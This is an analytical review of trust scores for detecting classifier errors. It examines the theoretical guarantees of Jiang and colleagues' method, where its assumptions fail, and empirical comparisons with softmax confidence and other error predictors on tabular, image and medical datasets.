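Theorem 4 assumes that the conditions of Theorem 3 hold for every class, and uses the bound on the filter's error to draw a conclusion about labels. Let *b* be the distance from an input to the true high-density set of the predicted class, and *a* the distance to that of the nearest other class. Let ε be the filter's largest Hausdorff error in any class. The theorem also assumes a margin γ between 0 and 1 such that, whenever an input's distance to one class is less than 1 − γ times its distance to another, the first class is the more probable label.

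Under these conditions, with high probability and enough data, the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier whenever

$$\text{trust score} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\varepsilon}{b + \varepsilon}\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right)$$

and agrees with it whenever

$$\frac{1}{\text{trust score}} < 1 - \gamma - \frac{\varepsilon}{a + \varepsilon}\left(\frac{b}{a} + 1\right)$$

The proof is short. The filter's error can shift each distance by at most ε, so the trust score is at least (*a* − ε)/(*b* + ε). Rearranging that fraction gives *a*/*b* minus the last term in the first condition. If the score satisfies the condition, *a*/*b* must therefore be less than 1 − γ. By the margin assumption, the other class is then more probable than the predicted one, so the Bayes-optimal classifier would not have made this prediction. The second half swaps the two distances. (With three or more classes, the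 printed proof overlooks that the filter's error can change which other class looks nearest. Defining *a* as the distance to the class that is truly nearest fixes this.)

With a perfect filter, ε is zero. For γ = 0.2, a score below 0.8 then means disagreement, a score above 1.25 means agreement, and the theorem guarantees nothing for scores in between. An imperfect filter widens that middle range. Suppose the measured distances are 1 to the nearest other class and 2 to the predicted class, for a score of 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the true ratio is at most 1.1/1.9, or 0.58, which is below 0.8, so the prediction still counts as a disagreement. If ε is 0.5, the true ratio could be as high as 1.5/1.5 = 1, and no conclusion follows.

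Nobody can do this calculation on real data, because both ε and γ are unknown. The theorems bound ε only up to a constant that depends on the unknown density, and γ is a property of the whole distribution of inputs and labels. The conditions as printed also contain the true distances *a* and *b*, which the filter only estimates. So Theorem 4 doesn't supply a cut-off for any particular dataset, and anyone who wants one has to choose it using labelled examples.

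One strength of the theorem is that it holds for all inputs and all classifiers at once. If the filtered sets are accurate, it applies regardless of how the classifier was built or whether it learned from the same training data.

The guarantee depends mostly on the margin assumption, which states that if a class is closer by a sufficient margin, it is more probable. With a perfect filter, the theorem reduces to this assumption. Theorems 1 to 3 justify replacing true regions with training points, but they give no reason to believe that relative distance tracks probability.

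The assumption often fails when one class is rare, because the procedure estimates each class's region separately and ignores how common the class is. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and that the blood marker averages 3 in ill people, with the same spread as in healthy people. With α = 0.05, the ill class's high-density set runs from 1.04 to 4.96. A reading of 2.5 is inside that set, so its distance to the set is zero, and it is 0.54 outside the healthy set. Yet healthy people are so much more common that someone with this reading has an 83% chance of being healthy. The Bayes-optimal prediction is therefore "healthy", but its trust score falls towards zero as the filter gets more accurate. Increasing γ weakens the assumption, but no γ below 1 helps here because the ratio of distances is zero.

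The two high-density sets in this example also overlap, between 1.04 and 1.96. Both distances are zero there, so the ideal score is 0/0. With real training points, both distances are tiny but positive, and their ratio depends on where individual points fall.

### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose 51% of inputs in a region belong to class A and 49% to class B, so the Bayes-optimal classifier always predicts A there. If the region is much closer to A's high-density set than to B's, the margin assumption holds, because it requires only that A be more probable. A prediction of A can then have a trust score of 10, and the theorem correctly implies that it agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, but it is still wrong 49% of the time. A prediction of B in the same region has a score of 0.1, though it is right 49% of the time.

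With more classes, the gap can be larger. If ten classes are possible and the most probable has an 11% chance, a classifier that agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier is wrong 89% of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore claim only that the score can predict "when the classifier is making an unreasonable decision".

Where inputs almost determine their labels, agreeing with the Bayes-optimal classifier is nearly the same as being right. If the most probable label has at least a 99% chance for every input, a prediction that agrees with that classifier is at least 99% likely to be right, and one that disagrees is at most 1% likely to be right. Clean images of digits may come close to meeting this condition, but diagnoses and loan decisions usually don't.

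Error detection also needs a ranking, and Theorem 4 doesn't provide one. Suppose one input has a score of 10 in a region where labels split 51 to 49, and another has a score of 2 where they split 99 to 1. With γ = 0.2 and an accurate filter, the theorem certifies both predictions and allows this order, even though the first prediction is more likely to be wrong. The most typical inputs of each class, a fraction 1 − α, lie inside that class's high-density set, at distance zero. With a perfect filter, their scores for the right label are infinite unless they also lie inside another class's set, and the theorem gives no way to rank infinite scores against each other.

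*Know When to Abstain* instead compares the density *p*_c of inputs the classifier gets right with the density *p*_w of those it gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about deciding between two hypotheses, implies that among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a cut-off on the ratio *p*_c/*p*_w accepts the fewest wrong ones.

The paper's comparison of distances to right and wrong examples estimates this ratio. The paper proves that ranking by the *k*-th nearest example in each group becomes optimal as both groups grow, provided that *k* also grows without limit while becoming an ever smaller share of each group. The proof needs no margin assumption, but it gives no rate of convergence, and the paper acknowledges that the conditions may be hard to meet with finite samples. The estimate also requires many mistakes, and a network that fits its training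 data perfectly makes none on that data.

The same reasoning applies to a trust score without a filter, if it uses the *k*-th nearest point of each class instead of the nearest. Close to an input, the number of class A points within a distance *r* is about *n*_A *f*_A(*x*) *v_D* *r^D*, where *n*_A is the number of training points in A, *f*_A is its density and *v_D* is the volume of a ball of radius one. If the *k*-th A point is at distance *r*_A and the *k*-th B point at *r*_B, then

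$$\left(\frac{r_B}{r_A}\right)^D \approx \frac{n_A f_A(x)}{n_B f_B(x)} \approx \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)}$$

The left side is the trust score for a prediction of A, raised to the power *D*, and the right side is the odds of A against B. So with two classes, enough data and a large enough *k*, this version ranks predictions by their chance of being right. It also accounts for how common each class is, because the more common class has more points nearby. For the blood reading of 2.5, the odds of being healthy are about 4.9 to 1 and there is one coordinate, so the score for "healthy" approaches 4.9. The filtered score approaches zero, because the filter has removed the healthy people with readings near 2.5. In 20 dimensions, odds of 6.7 to 1 correspond to a score of only 1.1, and small errors in the distances matter much more.

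*k* has to grow with the sample size. If the score used only the single nearest point, then in the region split 51 to 49 it would be above 1 for class A in about 51% of training samples and below 1 in the rest, however large the samples were. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) gives conditions under which a vote among *k* neighbours matches the Bayes-optimal classifier. The conditions exclude a band around the boundary between the classes, whose width depends on how close the neighbours have to be and how sure one wants to be of the match. Outside the band, checking a classifier against such a vote would give a guarantee about its agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier, without assuming that distances to high-density sets track probabilities.

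### How the experiments differ from the theorems

Jiang and colleagues fixed *k* at 10 for the filter, but their theorems require it to grow at least as fast as log *n*. A density estimate from ten neighbours has a random error of about a third, and more data doesn't reduce it. The second term of the bound in Theorem 1, with β = 1, is proportional to √(log *n* / *k*). With *k* fixed at 10, this square root rises from 0.96 for 10,000 points to 1.18 for a million.

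The proof's constants are also far too large for datasets of this size. One lemma requires *k* to be at least 4*C*², where *C* is 16 log(2/δ) times the square root of *D* log *n*. For 10,000 points in two dimensions and 90% confidence, *k* would have to be about 169,000, which is more than the number of points. Constants in proofs like this are usually much larger than necessary, so *k* = 10 may work well anyway, but these theorems wouldn't explain why.

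The permitted range for *k*, which the paper describes as wide, runs from log *n* to *n* raised to the power 2β/(2β+*D*), ignoring constants and further logarithms. For 10,000 points and β = 1, the range is about 9 to 100 in two dimensions. In 20 dimensions, the upper limit is 2.3, which is below the lower limit, so the range is empty. In this simplified form, it stays empty in 20 dimensions until a class has about 5 × 10¹⁷ training points.

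The experiments on images used α = 0, which means no filtering. Theorems 3 and 4 don't cover this case, because they require α to be larger than the share of noise, and that share to be larger than zero. For perfectly clean data this is only a technicality, because the training points cover the whole class to within about (log *n*/*n*) to the power 1/*d*, and the proof of Theorem 4 works with any bound on the Hausdorff error. With noisy data, every stray point stays in the set, so the Hausdorff error is at least the distance from the worst stray to its class, however much data there is. Jiang and colleagues found that choosing another α by cross-validation didn't improve the results on images, which suggests that strays were not the main problem there.

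The theorems also assume that training points are independent draws from the same distribution as new inputs. The image experiments measured distances in layers of neural networks already trained on the same training set. Training pushes the examples a network has seen towards the correct side of its boundaries, so in a late layer they can be more neatly separated by class than new images are. The filtered set then accurately describes where the training examples lie but not where new members of the class will fall, and Theorem 4 has no term for that difference.

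## When does a trust score add to the classifier's own confidence?

If a classifier's probabilities were exactly right, its confidence would equal the chance that its prediction is correct, and no other score computed from the same input, including a trust score, could rank predictions better. A trust score can help only where the classifier's probabilities put predictions in the wrong order and the neighbouring training points contain information that corrects it. Rabanser and Papernot make a related point about their own error bound, which is that as a model's probabilities approach the true ones, its confidence also tends to rank its errors better. Trust scores should therefore add less when the classifier is better trained, and most of the experiments fit this.

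### The 2018 experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark datasets. For each one they trained a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression, which can only draw flat boundaries between classes. In each run they randomly split the data into two halves with the same mix of classes, built the trust score from one half and evaluated it on the other. They averaged the results over several runs.

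They measured precision at each percentile of the score. With 1,000 test predictions, precision at the 80th percentile is the accuracy among the 200 with the highest scores. For suspicious predictions, they reversed the order and measured the error rate among the 200 with the lowest scores. A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the plots of these two measures were inverses of each other. They contain the same information, because the total number of errors and the number in the bottom 200 together determine the number in the top 800, so winning on both plots should count as only one success.

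The trust score had higher precision than the classifier's confidence across these datasets and classifiers. It also beat a ratio that ignores the prediction, the distance to the second-nearest class divided by the distance to the nearest. The two scores differ only when the predicted class is not the nearest one, so the trust score's whole advantage over the ratio comes from ranking those predictions lower.

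The May 2018 version of the paper included four more baselines, all neural networks trained to predict the classifier's mistakes from its inputs, its confidence or both. The trust score outperformed these too, though later error predictors have been more competitive.

### A shrinking advantage

On Digits, a UCI set of small images of handwritten digits, Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network for more and more iterations and compared the scores at each stage. The trust score outperformed the network's own confidence throughout, but by less as the network became more accurate, so they concluded that the trust score adds less when the model is better. In the May version, they varied the batch size and learning rate on MNIST instead, and the trust score again beat the baselines by more when the network was less accurate.

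The conclusion is plausible, but part of the shrinkage comes from the lower error rate itself. Suppose that the lowest-scoring 10% of predictions always contain half of the errors when ranked by confidence and 60% when ranked by trust score. If the network gets 100 of 1,000 predictions wrong, the precision among the lowest 100 is 50% for confidence and 60% for the trust score. If it gets only 20 wrong, the figures are 10% and 12%. The lead falls from ten points to two, although each ranking still captures the same share of errors. AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate in this way, so it is a fairer test of whether the trust score's advantage shrinks.

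### How accurate is the nearest-neighbour classifier?

With two classes, simple arithmetic answers part of the question that one of Jiang and colleagues' reviewers asked about the nearest-neighbour classifier. When it disagrees with the base classifier, one of them must be right and the other wrong. If the base classifier has accuracy *p*, the nearest-neighbour classifier has accuracy *q*, and they disagree on a fraction *m* of inputs, then the share of disagreements in which the base classifier is wrong is

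$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - p}{2m}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 predictions from a base classifier that gets 100 of them wrong and disagrees with the nearest-neighbour classifier on 120.

| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Base classifier's errors in the 120 disagreements | Its errors in the 880 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 90 (75%) | 10 (1.1%) |
| 90% | 60 (50%) | 40 (4.5%) |
| 84% | 30 (25%) | 70 (8.0%) |

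So with two classes, a trust score below 1 indicates a probable error only if the nearest-neighbour classifier is more accurate than the classifier being scored. In that case, the obvious remedy is to use the nearest-neighbour classifier instead, which would cut the error rate from 10% to 4% in the first row.

The last row is a better argument for trust scores, because the base classifier is still about three times as likely to be wrong when the two classifiers disagree, even though the nearest-neighbour classifier is clearly worse. That is useful if the same predictions don't already rank low by confidence. With three or more classes, the two classifiers can disagree and both be wrong, which raises the share of errors among disagreements.

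### Same neighbours, different classifiers

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) test this more directly in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, comparing several scores on the same datasets with three base classifiers, including a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network. They trained on 40% of each dataset, kept 10% for validation and tested on the rest. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, in percent. The last column is their own method, NeighborAgg, which learns to combine neighbours with the classifier's probabilities.

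| Dataset | Base classifier | Confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterRecognition | Logistic regression | 85.3 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 99.1 |
| LetterRecognition | Random forest | 93.9 | 94.6 | 91.0 | 96.5 |
| LetterRecognition | Multilayer perceptron | 90.7 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| Landsat | Logistic regression | 88.1 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 93.4 |
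| Landsat | Random forest | 90.3 | 89.3 | 88.5 | 91.2 |
| Landsat | Multilayer perceptron | 84.4 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 91.8 |
| CardDefault | Logistic regression | 65.2 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |
| CardDefault | Random forest | 68.9 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| CardDefault | Multilayer perceptron | 69.0 | 68.5 | 60.2 | 69.7 |

Confidence beat the trust score in six of the nine rows, a much worse result for the trust score than in 2018. The difference may come from the datasets or the metric. Xiong and colleagues also used the official code, which doesn't filter the training data by default, and they describe the trust score without mentioning a filter.

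LetterRecognition is the most informative case. It has 20,000 examples of 26 letters, with each example described by 16 numbers. Distances between raw inputs don't depend on the base classifier, so the neighbours are the same in all three rows and only the predictions change. The trust score scored more than ten points higher than confidence for logistic regression, but two to three points lower for the two more flexible classifiers.

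The simplest explanation is that letters form clusters that logistic regression's flat boundaries cut through, so the nearest neighbours reveal many of its mistakes. A forest or a neural network can learn the clusters itself and is left with harder cases, on which the neighbours are often wrong too. The AUPR-Error results also fit this explanation. Confidence scored 61% for logistic regression and only 40% for the multilayer perceptron, even though its AUROC was lower for logistic regression, which suggests that logistic regression made many more errors. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which would show whether the explanation is right.

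CardDefault shows that a simple base classifier isn't enough for the trust score to win. The task is to predict whether a credit-card customer will default, and the trust score lost even with logistic regression. No method in the table reached 70%, so the labels may be hard to predict from anything in the data. Another possible reason is that CardDefault mixes sums of money with small codes for things like late payments, whereas LetterRecognition and Landsat each use a single scale for all their features. Xiong and colleagues used the original features for their own distances. If nobody rescaled CardDefault, the sums of money would have dominated its distances.

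On Landsat, a set of satellite measurements, the trust score beat the multilayer perceptron's confidence by 3.7 points. Most of that lead disappears when the confidence is temperature-scaled, which requires fitting only one number. The scaled confidence also has a higher AUPR-Error than the trust score, 46% against 42%. On LetterRecognition, scaling raised the multilayer perceptron's AUROC by three points, so its effect on the ranking isn't always small. Temperature scaling is worth trying before building an index of neighbours.

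The CardDefault rows also give a rough measure of noise. With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the ranking, so the two confidence columns should be identical. They differ by up to half a point, so gaps of that size elsewhere in the table mean little.

### Learning to combine the two

NeighborAgg asks whether neighbours and confidence are better together, which is more useful to know than which one wins alone. For a new input, it finds the *K* nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance to a similarity, *e* raised to the power of minus the distance. With *C* classes, this gives a list **h** of *C* × *K* similarities. The classifier supplies a second list, **p**, of *C* probabilities. NeighborAgg then computes

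$$\mathbf{t} = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}^{T}\,\sigma\left(\left[\mathbf{W}_h\mathbf{h} \,\|\, \mathbf{W}_p\mathbf{p}\right]\right)\right)$$

The matrices **W**_h and **W**_p weight the two sources, and the double bar joins the results into one list. σ is a nonlinear function, and **W** combines everything into one number per class. The score for a prediction is the entry of **t** for the predicted class.

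Xiong and colleagues fit the weights on the validation set by training **t** to predict the true label. NeighborAgg is therefore a second classifier whose inputs are the first one's probabilities and the neighbours' similarities. With five neighbours per class, which they recommend for tabular data, it has 5,408 weights for LetterRecognition, fitted to 2,000 validation examples. A trust score has no weights, so some of NeighborAgg's advantage over it comes from extra labelled data.

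NeighborAgg had a higher AUROC than the classifier's own confidence in every row of the table, but it wasn't always the best method tested. For logistic regression on CardDefault, ConfidNet, a learned error predictor, reached 68.8%, against NeighborAgg's 67.6%.

That alone doesn't prove the neighbours helped, because a model fitted to the probabilities could improve on the largest probability without using neighbours. So Xiong and colleagues also trained one version on the probabilities alone and another on the neighbours alone, using seven tabular datasets. The full method beat both on almost all of them. They highlight gains of 8.8% on SensorLessDrive, which has 11 classes, and 3% on BankMarketing, which has two. This is better evidence that the two sources complement each other than any comparison of trust score with confidence, because the probabilities-only version learned from the same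 validation labels.

The neighbours-only version also outperformed the trust score. Distances to several neighbours in every class contain more information than the trust score's two distances, and fitted weights can account for classes that are easily confused. On CardDefault, with logistic regression, NeighborAgg's performance improved as *K* rose from one and then levelled off.

On Landsat, the fitted weights suggest that neighbours and probabilities are useful for different classes. Classes whose neighbours got large weights tended to have small weights on their probabilities, with a correlation of −0.90, but this is based on only six classes.

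### Why the trust score won on CIFAR-10

Xiong and colleagues ran the same comparison on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). Each cell below gives AUROC, then AUPR-Error, in percent.

| Dataset | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.5 / 46.7 | 96.4 / 78.5 | 96.4 / 81.0 |
| FashionMNIST | 91.3 / 44.2 | 91.3 / 47.3 | 91.5 / 48.8 |
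| CIFAR-10 | 83.7 / 54.4 | 87.0 / 63.3 | 87.5 / 65.3 |

The trust score did well here, and combining neighbours with probabilities improved on it only slightly. On CIFAR-10, NeighborAgg's half-point lead is smaller than the variation between runs. NeighborAgg measured Euclidean distances between features from the base classifier's backbone (the layers before its final classification step). Xiong and colleagues don't specify which features they used for the trust score.

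They don't give the accuracy of the base classifiers either, but their results for the Mahalanobis distance allow a rough estimate. This distance measures how far an input is from the centre of a class after allowing for the spread of the data. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was only 55.7%, barely better than guessing. For a ranking this close to random, AUPR-Error should be slightly above the error rate, and the version of AUPR that targets correct predictions should be slightly above the accuracy. The reported values were 23.5% and 82.9%, which suggests the classifier's accuracy was between about 77% and 83%.

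That is low for the network used, a ResNet-50, perhaps because the standard version was designed for much larger photographs. The MNIST network also looks weak. The same reasoning puts its accuracy below about 97%, whereas the digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in 2016 was right 98.3% of the time. Confidence ranked that classifier's errors with an AUROC of 97%, slightly above the trust score's 96.4% here. The comparison is only approximate because the two networks made different errors, but it suggests that the trust score made up for confidence that ranked errors poorly, rather than improving on confidence that already ranked them well.

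### Adding a distance can make the ranking worse

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tested a combination of confidence and distance on CIFAR-10 with a much better classifier, a ResNet-18 adapted to small images that was 92.9% accurate. The distance was simpler than a trust score. It was measured from the input's features to the centroid, or average position, of correctly classified examples of the predicted class. Because it ignored the other classes, it could show that an image was unusual for a cat but not that it was closer to the dogs.

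A logistic regression fitted to 1,000 separate images combined this distance with confidence and entropy, a measure of how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities.

| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 92.3% | 8 |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 8 |
| Centroid distance | 82.2% | 48 |
| Confidence and entropy | 92.4% | 8 |
| All three | 88.1% | 34 |

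Adding the distance lowered AUROC by 4.2 points, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 4.9 points from resampling the test images. This interval reflects only the choice of test images. Gogulapati trained the network once, and another training run might give a different result.

The loss also reduced the number of predictions a system could accept. Gogulapati chose cut-offs with a statistical guarantee that at most 5% of accepted predictions would be wrong. With 1,000 labelled images for setting the cut-off, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images and the three-part score accepted 80.6%. With 250, entropy accepted 70.8%, but no cut-off on the three-part score met the guarantee.

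Adding the distance made the ranking worse, even though the regression could have given it a weight of zero. This can happen because logistic regression is fitted to make probabilities accurate, not to put predictions in the right order. By one measure of calibration, the three-part score was slightly better than the combination of confidence and entropy.

Gogulapati suggests, without testing it, that this happens because confidence values crowd near 100%. The standard deviation of confidence on the fitting images was 7.4 points, so predictions at 99% and 99.99% are only 0.13 standard deviations apart. That small gap may separate risky predictions from safe ones, and even a modest weight on a noisy distance can change their order. This would explain why most of the damage was among the most trusted predictions. When the system accepted 90% of the images, the three-part score let through 286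 errors, almost the same as the 283 for confidence alone.

Gogulapati also suggests that the distance was too weak a signal, or that it overlapped too much with confidence. The experiment didn't include a trust score, so it isn't evidence that combining one with confidence would also fail.

### A more careful combination

Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, avoids the crowding problem by combining percentiles instead of raw values. It first removes the directions in which the features vary most, on the theory that confidence already captures the information in them. It then measures an image's distance to the 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class. Finally, it converts the distance and the confidence to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, and adds the logarithms of these percentiles with a weight chosen on the validation set.

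That weight gave confidence between 70% and 95% of the total, depending on the network. On excess AURC, CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of 385 tests on corrupted and unusual photographs, and its three losses were tiny. A score that consists mostly of confidence can hardly do much worse than confidence alone, but CANARY's gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 85.4% to 85.5% for one network and from 83.2% to 84.1% for another.

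The networks that gained most were those whose confidence ranked errors poorly, and they weren't always the least accurate. Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, that differed only in the last stage of training. The first was 84.5% accurate on ordinary test photographs, and its confidence had an AUROC of 87.8%. The second was slightly more accurate, at 85.1%, but its confidence had a lower AUROC, 86.5%. On the corrupted and unusual photographs, CANARY improved AUROC by 0.08 points for the first and 0.42 points for the second.

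The transformer comparison refines the conclusion from Digits. The Digits experiment couldn't separate the effect of a network's accuracy from that of the quality of its confidence, because longer training usually improves both. In the transformer comparison, the more accurate network gained more from the neighbours because its confidence was worse at ranking errors. The AUROC of a classifier's confidence on ordinary validation data is therefore a better guide than its accuracy to whether distances are worth adding.

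Removing the main directions of variation mattered less than Shin and Kim's theory suggests. On Swin-B, where CANARY's gains were comparatively large, removing 512 directions instead of none changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points. An ordinary neighbour distance to the predicted class, given a small weight and combined by percentile, worked about as well.

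## How well do trust scores work on images?

Trust scores usually rank a neural network's errors on images no better than the network's own confidence does, and sometimes clearly worse. The main exceptions are simple networks and networks whose confidence ranked errors unusually badly. Jiang and colleagues were the first to report this weakness, a few months after proposing the score.

### The results behind the weaker claim

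The May 2018 version of the trust score paper tested the method on images only from MNIST and ImageNet, and concluded that the trust score "consistently outperforms" the classifier's confidence. The October version dropped the ImageNet experiment, which had compared layers of the InceptionV3 network, and instead tested four sets of small images: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (street-view photographs of house numbers).

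The networks classified 99.07% of test images correctly on MNIST, 95.45% on SVHN, 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues measured distances in three ways, using the logits, the activations of the layer just before them, and those activations reduced to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis. They didn't filter the training data because filtering didn't help.

None of the three made much difference, and the trust score improved on confidence slightly or not at all. Jiang and colleagues called CIFAR-100 "essentially a negative result". They published curves instead of summary figures, so later tests have no AUROC to compare with. The new experiments are consistent with the weaker claim in their October abstract.

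On MNIST, trust scores had little room to improve the accuracy among high-scoring predictions, one of the paper's two measures. The network made only 93 mistakes on 10,000 test images, so even a perfect score could have raised that accuracy by less than one point. The CIFAR-100 network made 2,952 mistakes, and a perfect score could have raised its accuracy by almost 30 points, so the negative result there needs another explanation.

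### An independent comparison

In 2019, Charles Corbière and four colleagues tested the trust score on the same four datasets in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. They copied the 2018 paper's network designs, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and SVHN and a larger one, VGG-16, for the two CIFAR sets. They also tested a much simpler perceptron with one hidden layer on MNIST and added a dataset of road scenes called CamVid. They wanted to promote their own error predictor, ConfidNet, but had no obvious stake in whether the trust score beat confidence.

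Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) reported averages over five runs for every dataset except CamVid in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. The table gives AUPR-Error in percent.

| Dataset and network | Error rate | Confidence, 2019 | Trust score, 2019 | Confidence, five runs | Trust score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 2% | 37.7 | 52.2 | 47.3 | 52.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.8% | 35.1 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 33.5 |
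| SVHN | 5% | 48.2 | 43.3 | 46.2 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 45.4 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33% | 72.0 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| CamVid | – | 48.5 | 20.4 | – | – |

The error rates are estimated from the five-run results. Subtracting the excess AURC from the AURC gives the AURC of a perfect ranking, which depends only on the error rate. By these estimates, the convolutional networks were about as accurate as those of Jiang and colleagues, or slightly less accurate on the CIFAR sets. Relative to the error rates, which serve as baselines, an AUPR-Error of 67% on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than 52% on MNIST.

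The trust score clearly beat confidence only on the perceptron. Its lead there shrank from 14.5 points in 2019 to about 5 in the five-run average, which is the safer estimate. The lead shrank because confidence improved by almost ten points between the two papers, while the trust score barely changed. That improvement is nearly six times the spread that Corbière and colleagues report among their five runs, so luck in a single training run is an unlikely explanation. They may have trained or selected the networks differently.

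Even that lead nearly disappears on other metrics. The trust score's AUROC was 97.4%, against 97.3%, and FPR95 was about 15% for both. AUPR-Error is higher when errors fill the very bottom of the ranking, and the trust score seems to have done better only there. It would help someone with time to check only the most suspicious digits find more mistakes, but would offer no advantage to someone who wanted to catch nearly all of them.

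On MNIST, the trust score and confidence tied for the convolutional network, which made only about 80 mistakes. The difference between them was smaller than either one's spread between runs. On SVHN, confidence was slightly ahead, by about as much as the trust score varied between runs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, confidence led by at least three times the spread.

The CIFAR-10 difference would matter in practice. The network gets about 880 of 10,000 test images wrong. If a system set its cut-off low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions, it would also accept about 430 of those errors using confidence as the score, and about 480 using the trust score.

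In Xiong and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the trust score had a higher AUROC than the classifier's confidence. The trust score's AUROC was almost the same as the 87.9% it reached in the five-run comparison, but confidence reached only 83.7%, compared with 91.2% in the five runs. The two networks made different errors, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the trust score seems to have done better than confidence only where confidence was weaker.

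### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers report that they ran Google's trust-score code, but not which layer's features they gave it. ConfidNet used the next-to-last layer, but the trust score may have used a different one. Raw pixels are unlikely, at least for CIFAR-10, because photographs with similar pixels often show different things, and a score based on pixels would be unlikely to reach an AUROC of 88%. The researchers don't mention filtering either, so they probably kept the code's default, which doesn't filter. A better choice of layer might have helped, though Jiang and colleagues tried three layers and found little difference.

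CamVid is a poor test of the method because the researchers used only a small random sample of the training pixels as neighbours. A network called SegNet labelled every pixel of a road scene as one of 11 things, such as road, car or pedestrian. Sampling the training pixels puts the nearest neighbour further away, and a small object such as a distant pedestrian may lose nearly all its pixels.

*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Corbière's doctoral thesis, gives the same CamVid averages, with a spread of about one point for the trust score. So the 28-point gap isn't due to chance, but repeating the experiment doesn't restore the neighbours lost when the training data was thinned. The result is a reason for caution about heavy thinning to save time, but it gives little evidence of how a full trust score would perform.

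### Was there anything left for the neighbours to find?

One possible reason for the losses is that confidence already used all the relevant information in the network's features. This can be roughly checked with ConfidNet, a small network that takes the classifier's next-to-last layer as input. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, which is usually high when the classifier is right and low when it is wrong.

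Corbière trained ConfidNet in two stages. The first used the classifier's existing features, and the second also adjusted ConfidNet's own copy of the layers that produce them. The thesis reports AUPR-Error after each stage, shown here beside the five-run results for the other scores.

| Dataset and network | Confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet, existing features | ConfidNet, adjusted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
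| MNIST, perceptron | 47.3 | 52.1 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 36.1 | 33.5 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| SVHN | 46.2 | 44.8 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 50.2 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

On MNIST, the existing features contained a good deal of information that confidence had missed about which predictions were correct. The trust score captured some of this information for the perceptron but none for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which learns from the same network's features, did no better than confidence until it could change those features. The negative result on CIFAR-100 is therefore not specific to nearest-neighbour methods.

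The CIFAR-100 network's accuracy suggests why. It classified 95.6% of its training images correctly but only 66.0% of the validation images, which it hadn't trained on. If it mistakes a new photograph of a seal for an otter, the photograph's features in a late layer resemble those of otters. The training images nearby are nearly all real otters, because the network has learned to place almost every training seal somewhere else. The wrong prediction therefore gets a high trust score. This explanation applies most directly to the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, who are known to have used late layers.

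If that is the problem, measuring distances to labelled images that the network hasn't trained on might help, though there would be fewer neighbours to choose from. Corbière and colleagues tried the equivalent for ConfidNet, training it on a validation set a ninth the size of the training set. AUPR-Error rose by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, and for the MNIST perceptron it fell from 59.7% to 38.2%. They blame the small number of errors in the validation set. A trust score doesn't need examples of errors, so it might suffer less from the change, but this experiment didn't test trust scores.

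### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues ran a broader test, with nine scores on six sets of medical images. Three sets contain images 28 pixels wide of colon tissue, kidney cells, and organs in CT scans. The others contain chest X-rays with and without signs of pneumonia, breast ultrasound scans, and retina photographs 512 pixels wide. The team trained each network five times and measured the trust score in its next-to-last layer.

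None of the nine scores consistently beat softmax confidence. Repeating most of the comparison, including the trust score, with two other network designs led to the same conclusion. Even ConfidNet, which had won on every dataset in its inventors' own test, did not consistently beat softmax confidence. That is a reason to be cautious about any method's results in the paper that introduces it, including the trust score's.

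The trust score did well on four of the six datasets and much worse than the others on kidney cells and chest X-rays. (One of the four successes, on breast ultrasound, carries little weight. That dataset has 780 images, of which a fifth were for testing, so there were only about 40 errors to rank.)

To find out why, Bernhardt and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of each network's features. The classes were less clearly separated on the two datasets where the trust score failed. This makes sense, because when classes overlap, the distances to the nearest point of each class are similar, and their ratio depends on chance differences in where the training points fall. But they examined the maps after seeing the results and judged the separation by eye. Reducing hundreds of coordinates to two also distorts distances, and six datasets are too few to establish the pattern.

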